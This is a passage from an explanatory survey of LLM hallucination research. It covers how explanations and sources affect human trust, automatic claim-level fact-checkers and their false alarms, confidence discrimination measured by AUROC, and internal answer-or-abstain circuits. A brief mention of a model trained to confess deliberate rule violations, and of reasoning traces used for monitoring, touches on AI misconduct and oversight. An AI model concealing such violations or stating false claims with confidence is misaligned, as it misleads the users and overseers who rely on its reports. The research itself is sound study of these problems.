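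The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the average share of correct final answers, calculated from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

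When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the study used questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. It also raised their average confidence when the answer was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

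Explanations may still be worth keeping, because Theta was wrong half the time, much more often than most current systems. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would give more correct answers with explanations and sources together than with sources alone. The combination also did better than an explanation alone in both columns. Its benefit depends on good links, so the citation failures that Fan and colleagues measured would weaken it.

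*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who could not look anything up. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. Some participants saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, and some saw a summary, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users. The rest saw an explanation written afterwards, which gave arguments either for the answer or both for and against it.

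| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the full reasoning. This does not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly when shown either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides, compared with 53.8% when shown only the answer.

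Participants who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each condition had only 25 participants. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The 14.6-point gain in accepting right answers is therefore better supported than the 7.3-point drop in accepting wrong ones.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning seems to have made them suspicious, and in this sample the suspicion was often justified.

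The format of a system's reasoning can mislead readers in a similar way. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single mistake in some of it. Participants preferred formats with a plan or a list of sub-questions, but they were better at detecting and locating mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led them to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to trust the reasoning highly with little willingness to check it.

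This counts against the claim that decomposition makes errors easier to see, but the evidence comes mainly from arithmetic and logic puzzles. For the multi-hop factual questions, the team planted mistakes in only two of the six formats, neither of which was plain step-by-step reasoning. The study therefore does not show which format best exposes a false fact.

### What experts overlook

Expertise helps people find some errors but hardly helps with others. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists to write questions about their own papers and comment aloud on the answers. The scientists first looked for faults without guidance, then worked through a list of questions based on known types of error.

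Without guidance, all ten experts noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, after spotting a mistake in their own name. According to the study's table, eight experts identified such details once the list prompted them to look, although the text mentions only five. Even five is a large increase, but the list may not account for all of it, because the experts were reading the answers for a second time and the study had no comparison group.

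The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and fairly old model, so the study does not show how often current systems invent citation details. Its findings about readers are more likely to still apply. The scientists judged what they knew well and overlooked the names, dates and page numbers that another reader would need to find the source. They were also much better placed than most users to catch misinterpretations, because they were asking about papers they had written.

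### When an imperfect explanation helps

According to Young, Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be very informative for someone monitoring a model even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. The same argument applies to factual answers, because any intermediate statement, such as the actor's name in the "Dune" example, might expose the error.

Evidence suggests that explanations can reveal errors when they contradict themselves. Of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, three were inconsistent. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Readers could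 find a contradiction by comparing the explanation's statements, even if the explanation did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

When an explanation is consistent but rests on a false premise, no contradiction alerts the reader to the error. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, an aeroacoustics expert asked the system about "BVI noise". It expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and gave a coherent account of the wrong subject. A specialist would notice this immediately, but anyone else would need a reason to doubt the expansion and would then have to look it up.

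Looking things up helps, but it is often not enough to correct an error. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of person who checks. Even among people who opened a source, 63% of answers still matched Theta's wrong one. Most participants (189 of 308) did not open any links.

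## Whether checking claim by claim catches the remaining errors

Where readers do not check the sources, software can check every claim in an answer automatically. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the atomic claims from the answer. Some systems also rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
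3. A model reads each claim with its evidence and labels it as supported or unsupported. Some systems have a further label for claims that the evidence does not settle.
4. The software reports the share of claims that have support.

Developers use the overall share to compare models, and that share can be about right even when many individual labels are wrong. A product can also use the labels to warn readers or to rewrite doubtful claims, but this requires much more accurate labels.

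### The supported share

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a standard measure. For an answer y with a list A of atomic claims, and a source C that the user trusts, the score is:

f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[C supports a]

The sum runs over every claim a in A, and |A| is the number of claims. The term 1[C supports a] equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. An answer with 27 supported claims out of 30 scores 90%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it does not refuse. An answer with ten claims has the same weight as one with sixty.

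The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

FActScore tested three commercial systems on biographies of 183 people, with human annotators labeling the claims. The share of claims judged supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is the main argument for judging individual claims rather than whole sentences.

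ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least often. PerplexityAI's score fell by about half, despite its access to search. These systems are too old to indicate current error rates, but the pattern fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models have to guess facts that rarely appear in their training text.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When the team checked 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people against the whole web, they found support for three. One of the three gave the title of a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention.

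Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built automatic checkers, with a reported error rate below 2%. That rate is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. To stay below 2%, the team had to use different checkers for different systems. One checker, ChatGPT without any documents, came within 3.3 points of the human score for PerplexityAI. But it was no better than random guessing at identifying individual unsupported claims, scoring 25.4 against 25.7 on a scale that combines precision and recall.

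FActScore also doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out, so a model could score 100% by writing one safe sentence. LongFact, the test of long answers mentioned earlier, uses a score called F1@K, which also counts how close an answer comes to K supported claims, the number readers are assumed to want. Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on this test, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 when K was 64. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178, so the result depends heavily on how long an answer the evaluator thinks readers want.

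### Searching the web for each claim

Jerry Wei's team introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, with LongFact in 2024. SAFE searches Google instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it can check claims on almost any subject. For each claim, a model writes five queries in turn, using earlier results to write the next query, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

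SAFE reads only the short snippets that Google shows below each link, but Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later section of the page. In one of their examples, an answer cited a review article about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, for a claim about a rare particle decay. The article supports the claim, but SAFE rejected it because the snippets showed only that the article was a general review. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look true.

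Short extracts also led to wrong verdicts in FActScore. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from the checker that was best at judging individual claims. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. To show that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, a checker may have to read the whole page. In another 17%, the retrieved passages included the right one, but others misled the checker.

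### Agreement with people

Fan and colleagues compared the verdicts of three automatic judges, including HalluHard's, which can read full sources, with those of the two students who had checked about 120 claims by hand.

| Comparison | Agreement that the reference is correct | Agreement that the source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
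| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

These gaps are small in absolute terms. The percentages in the last column are consistent with the students agreeing on 99 of 107 claims and only those 99 being used to test the judges. In that case, HalluHard's judge matched the students on 87 claims and SAFE on 81, a difference of six. The test would also have left out the claims that people found hardest, so the judge's 87.9% may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

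In a separate check on law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on whether a claim was supported. The reviewer was confirming or rejecting existing verdicts, which may have raised the agreement rate.

Many disagreements were about how strict to be. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching, and added sample questions for physics students. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the questions were not in the book. The OpenAI model and the students who judged the claim accepted the questions as illustrations of the book's advice. More evidence would not settle a case like this, because both judges had correct information about what the book contained.

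### When most warnings are false alarms

Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 2 of them false, and a checker is right 88% of the time on both true and false claims. On average, it flags 2 × 0.88 = 1.8 of the false claims and 28 × 0.12 = 3.4 of the true ones, so only about a third of its roughly five warnings are correct. It also has a 23% chance of missing at least one false claim.

The share of correct warnings depends on how many claims are false to begin with:

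| False claims out of 30 | Claims flagged at 88% accuracy | Flagged claims that are false | Same, at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 34% | 58% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 65% | 83% |
| 15 | 15.0 | 88% | 95% |

The same checker therefore becomes less useful as the answers improve. Even at 92.5% accuracy, the rate at which the two students agreed, slightly fewer than half the warnings in the two-error case would be correct. The checker also underestimates the share of true claims. In that case 93% are true, but the checker with 88% accuracy reports 83%.

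The example assumes that the checker is equally accurate on true and false claims. Fan and colleagues do not publish separate figures for the two, and a checker that rarely rejects true claims would do better. Min and colleagues' results still show the expected pattern. On their measure of how well a checker identifies unsupported claims, the best checker scored 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's, which had the fewest unsupported claims.

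### What claim extraction loses

A checker can judge only the claims it receives. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four ways of extracting claims, including their own, Claimify, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They ran all four with GPT-4o and used the same model for most of the grading.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Verdicts that changed when context was added |
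|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| SAFE's extractor | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

About one in thirty claims from SAFE's extractor did not follow from the answer, so a checker would be testing claims that were not in it. The extractor also missed about one in eight checkable details, which were therefore never checked. VeriScore's claims were more faithful to the answer, but they left out nearly half of the checkable details. Claimify skips any ambiguous sentence it cannot resolve, so a falsehood in that sentence may go unchecked.

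The last column measures the effect of lost context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim may be just "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could then find that he opposes regulation of healthcare, and the checker would reject an accurate sentence. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, the researchers added it to each claim, searched again and compared the two verdicts. Some verdicts may have changed only because the second search returned different pages, so the figures could overstate the effect of context.

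Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to extract. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that says her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession. It also says that she became queen, but it leaves out how she regained her place, which is an essential part of the story, even if every claim it makes is true.

True claims can also add up to a false account. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, reordered them and wrote a new text in which each event followed the one before. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. In the reordered version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to provoke the violence.

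The researchers measured how often a checker scored the correct summary above the misleading one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.5% because it judged each event separately and each event had happened. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole text with the source, but it was still wrong in more than a third of the comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues then built a checker that also compares the order of events in the two texts. It scored 65.3%, only one point better than reading the whole text. Checking the order covers one kind of link between claims, but other kinds need their own checks. For example, an answer might mention a drug and a recovery, both real, in a way that wrongly suggests the drug caused the recovery.

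*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that readers infer more from a text than is stated in its individual sentences, so splitting the text can preserve every stated fact but lose what the text implies. The survey found no method of splitting a claim into atoms that is guaranteed to preserve the claim's truth.

### How finely to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains one claim about each state. An extractor could also produce the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists.

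How a sentence is split into claims affects its score. Suppose only California had introduced a ban. The original sentence would score 0% as one claim, 50% as two, and 80% with the three extra claims added, although it would be no more accurate. Two FActScores are therefore comparable only if the same method extracted the claims for both.

Zheng and colleagues found that one model did much better when checking whole texts than when checking atomic claims, so finer splitting can harm checking. But they designed the texts so that every small unit would be true, which is the worst case for atomic checking. When the error is an ordinary one, such as a wrong date, splitting gives the search program a specific claim to look up.

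Evidence on ordinary errors is mixed. *SoK* reports that splitting an answer into claims can make checking more accurate but also adds noise, and sometimes makes the checker's job harder. Metropolitansky and Larson left claim size out of their comparison because smaller claims did not consistently help in three earlier studies they cite. A system could check both the separate claims and the whole answer, since each check can find errors the other misses.

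### Rewriting the flagged claims

After a checker flags a claim, a model can rewrite it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this on four sets of European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and checked the general medical ones against five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claims the checker refuted, for up to three rounds. The team ran every question three times with each of four search settings, producing 1,920 final answers.

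The checker refuted 606 claims in the first round, counting repeats. The researchers audited all of them by hand:

- 284 contradicted the guidelines and were real hallucinations.
- 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong.
- 50 were correct according to another source, and nothing in the guidelines directly contradicted them.
- 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines.

Fewer than half of the warnings were therefore about real hallucinations. A clinician confirmed these, but the paper describes no similar review of the 235 warnings that the team attributed to mistakes by the checker, so some of those may also be about real hallucinations.

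The paper reports that the process cut hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, from 284 claims to 32 final answers with a genuine error. But this compares claims with answers, and the 32 answers contained 49 errors, so the comparable reduction is about sixfold.

The 49 also include only claims that the checker still refuted when the rewriting stopped. To estimate how many errors the checker had accepted, the clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that a second checker had disputed, so the weighted estimate is lower, at 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450 errors (95% confidence interval: 95 to 963).

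On this estimate, the checker accepted more errors than it caught. If the rewriting left the accepted errors unchanged, the total fell by one-third, from about 740 to about 500. Across the uncertainty interval, the same calculation gives reductions from about one-fifth to three-fifths. Even the largest of these is far short of a tenfold reduction.

Rewriting also damaged correct claims. The researchers grouped repeated versions of the same claim and recorded what happened to each group:

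| Outcome | Real hallucinations | Correct claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker or vaguer | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed the same despite the objection | 1 | 12 |
| Checker still objected after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The process turned about two correct claims into errors for every five hallucinations it repaired. When the checker wrongly objects to a correct claim, the rewriting model finds it hard to satisfy the objection without making the claim false or vague. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors that the checker still refuted in the final answers.

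A second checker would have prevented some of this damage, but the mistakes the two models share limit how much it can help. When GPT-5.4 checked the same 606 claims against the same passages, it refuted 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly refuted. If the system had rewritten only the claims that both models refuted, 61% of the rewritten claims would have been real hallucinations, up from 47%, but 50 real hallucinations would have been left unchanged.

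Any single run of the whole process caught only 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some errors that a run didn't catch may have been absent from its answer rather than missed by the checker.

The study does not compare this process with giving GPT-5.4 the guidelines before it answered, which might have prevented many of the errors. It also covers only one specialty and relies on one clinician. Its results are still a strong reason not to treat a checker's verdicts as the truth when measuring how well a correction system works.

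Most of the hallucinations were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or an overstated recommendation. One accepted claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. A program that compares numbers directly could catch errors like this more reliably than a language model. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against companies' filed data. In a test, it accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. This approach works only when a claim can be reduced to figures in a known record, so it could not judge whether an account of Mary I's life leaves out something essential.

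## Whether models can tell which of their answers are wrong

If a model could mark its own doubtful claims, checking its answers against outside evidence would take less work. It could also decline to answer, search again or warn the reader. How useful this is depends on two easily confused properties of the model's confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a confidence of 60%, and gets 60 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches the share of correct answers. But it doesn't help the user find the 40 errors, since every answer has the same confidence. A second model gives 100% confidence to its 60 right answers and 0% to its 40 wrong ones. It is just as well calibrated, but it also has discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones, so a user could discard the 40 wrong answers.

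The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the scores are random or the model always says it is "60% sure".

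AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

### What it costs to remove the errors

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models still make factual errors mainly because they are poor at telling their true answers from their false ones. Their argument covers short questions with clear answers, often on obscure subjects, which the model answers from memory. They claim that models have improved on such questions mostly by learning more facts, and have hardly improved at recognizing where their knowledge ends. They conjecture that recognizing this limit is much harder than learning more facts, and that models may never do it perfectly.

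Most AUROC values collected from earlier studies of factual questions lie between about 0.70 and 0.85. The semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. The model can reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but this also withholds 52% of its correct answers, a loss they call a "utility tax". The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

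| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AUROC 0.71, errors cut to 5 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| AUROC 0.85, errors cut to 5 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| AUROC 0.95, errors cut to 5 | at least 71 | 5 | at most 24 |

The table takes the 5% target to mean five wrong answers per 100 questions asked, including those the model declines. A short calculation supports this reading. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then:

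AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

share of right answers kept = Φ(d + z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the share of wrong answers kept. Cutting 25 errors to 5 keeps 20% of them, so z is −0.84. An AUROC of 0.71 gives d = 0.78, so the model keeps Φ(−0.06), or 48%, of its right answers and loses 52%, the same loss as in the simulation. For an AUROC of 0.85, the formula gives a 27% loss, close to the published 28%. Even after the simulated model loses 52% of its right answers, 5 of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong.

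The range of 0.70 to 0.85 might be out of date, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are old models. The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA allows a rough comparison with models from late 2025. With the check, GPT-5 kept 42 of its 49 correct answers and 14 of its 44 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86 by the formulas above. The AUROC is also about 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro, about 0.78 for Grok 4 and about 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5. The range therefore still roughly described leading models a year ago.

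Yona and colleagues cite other findings that fit their conjecture. Probes, small programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, often fail on kinds of statement they were not trained on. Models also produce some errors with high internal confidence. Training a model to confess deliberate violations of its rules did not teach it to confess hallucinations, which suggests that it could not distinguish those errors from facts. Several studies found that longer reasoning made models hallucinate more and decline to answer less often.

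The last piece of evidence is a chart of results on SimpleQA Verified. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The few that made fewer errors did so by declining many questions, so they also gave fewer correct answers. No model on the chart knew most of the answers and rarely made a mistake.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

An empty corner on a chart might fill up as models improve. Some researchers have tried to prove something stronger, that no model can ever avoid hallucination. Ziwei Xu and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind in 2024, using a technique called diagonalization:

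1. List every model in some class that a computer program could enumerate: M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. List all possible questions in the same way.
2. Define a "truth" in which the correct answer to the first question differs from M₁'s answer, the correct answer to the second differs from M₂'s, and so on down the list.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many.

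The argument is valid, but its assumptions are far from ordinary use. It allows any computable function to be the truth, so the "facts" can be chosen to make the models fail. It shows that errors exist, but not how common they are or whether anyone would ask the questions that produce them. It also counts every output other than the correct one as a failure, including "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues use that last point in their reply. They describe a system that answers from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If hallucinating means stating a falsehood, this system never hallucinates. The example does not refute the theorem, which defines hallucination differently and would count most of the system's replies as failures. For a reader who wants to avoid false statements, the definition used by Kalai and colleagues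 is the relevant one.

Their example, the database system, is also very limited. According to Yona and colleagues, Kalavasis and others proved in 2025 that a model can push its hallucinations below a certain level only by drastically narrowing the range of what it produces. The database system has that narrow range. It also has perfect discrimination, because a program can check whether a question is in the database. A language model has no such list to check, because its information is spread over billions of parameters. It has to estimate whether an answer is correct. The practical dispute is therefore about how good that estimate can become, which has to be measured.

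### A test of the pessimistic view

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that measures both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognize gaps in that knowledge. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

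Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports two main scores besides accuracy. The net score, called the index in the first version, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The other score is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

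In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a net score of 54. Voss (2026) puts its hallucination rate at 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls it the model least likely to hallucinate. The benchmark's own page contradicts both. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. Voss probably used Argon's figure by mistake.

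The two official figures are enough to work out what Carbon did. If c is the share of correct answers, N the net score as a fraction and h the hallucination rate, then N = c − h(1 − c), and so:

c = (N + h)/(1 + h) = (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11 = 0.586

Carbon therefore answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none on the other 37%. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, it would have answered only 2% wrongly. The table also includes two other models for comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on v1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 3 Pro led the first version when it launched in November 2025, with an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

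| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (first version) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. In one year, wrong answers from Google's leading model on this benchmark fell from 41 to 5 per 100 questions, while its share of correct answers rose by 6 points. The question sets differ, so the exact changes are unreliable. Still, most of the improvement came from withholding answers that would have been wrong, which is the reverse of the pattern Yona and colleagues describe.

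A model can always make fewer errors by declining to answer more often, and Yona and colleagues warn against mistaking this for progress. They propose testing whether a method yields more correct answers at the same error rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Carbon beats both records on version 1.1 of the benchmark, where most models score lower than on the first version because it omits the easy questions.

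How good Carbon's discrimination is depends on something nobody has published, namely how many of the withheld questions it would have got right. The bell-curve formulas show what follows from different assumptions:

| Correct if Carbon answered everything | Correct answers lost by withholding | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 14% | 0.94 |
| 75% | 22% | 0.88 |
| 78% | 25% | 0.85 |
| 87% | 33% | 0.72 |

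If Carbon's AUROC were no higher than 0.85, the top of the range in the literature, Carbon would have to be able to answer about 78% of the questions correctly. That is ten points more than the most accurate model on the benchmark, which attempted around nine questions in ten. An AUROC near 0.71 would require 87%. Both accuracies are possible, but it seems more likely that Carbon separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than the methods in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed.

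The estimate is rough because it treats partial answers as withheld and relies on scores that the company rounds to whole numbers. The questions also cover subjects that vary widely in difficulty, so a model might do well by declining whole categories of obscure questions, without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones within a category. That would still help users, but the skill might not carry over to questions that are all about equally hard.

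Carbon still leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer, and about one in fourteen of the answers it does give is wrong. Its scores therefore do not refute the literal conjecture that models cannot separate truth from error perfectly. They do count against the more pessimistic practical claim that a model can become much more reliable only by giving up a large share of its correct answers. They also weaken the claim that longer reasoning makes abstention worse, because both Carbon and Argon had low hallucination rates at a high reasoning setting.

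### Signals inside the model

When a model answers a question it should have declined, it may have no internal sign that it might be wrong, or it may have one that does not affect its answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in ten open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. All of these components add their results to a running total, and the model uses the final total to calculate a score for every possible next token. The researchers compared two of these scores just before the model began its reply:

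margin = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

Half of the test used unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some were multi-hop questions with one of the necessary documents removed. The margin separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it did reflect whether a question could be answered. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. The share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

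Because the components' contributions are added together, the researchers could identify which ones affected the decision. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They also applied pressure to open all the gates, and later to close them. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total.

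In model after model, components in earlier layers built up a preference for answering that components in later layers reduced but did not reverse. For one unanswerable question put to a small Qwen model, the later layers lowered the margin in favour of answering only to +3.25, so the model answered. Multiplying the output of the components that favour answering by ten almost stopped the models from declining answerable questions, but multiplying the output of those that favour abstaining, even by a thousand, hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers.

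Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are failures of control, not of knowledge. To test this, they trained a small program to decide from the same components whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on, and the method gave similar gains on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The internal signals therefore contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer.

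This is compatible with the argument by Yona and colleagues that the information needed to spot an error is often missing even inside the model, because the two papers are about different things. A model can recognize from the input alone that a question has no known answer or that a passage has a gap in it. When a model misremembers a birthday, the question is answerable and nothing in it points to a problem. Success in detecting missing information therefore does not show that a model could detect errors of memory. Detecting missing information still matters a great deal for retrieval, since the passages a search returns often do not contain the answer.

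### Saying how sure it is

If a model cannot reliably tell its errors from its knowledge, answering and abstaining are both poor options in doubtful cases. Yona and colleagues propose that the model instead give its answer and state its doubt. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, and treat an error with a suitable warning as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

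The warning has to be informative. A model that hedged every answer equally would be like the one that always adds "60% sure". They therefore ask for "faithful uncertainty", a match between two things:

- Intrinsic uncertainty is how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again.
- Linguistic uncertainty is how much doubt the wording of the answer expresses.

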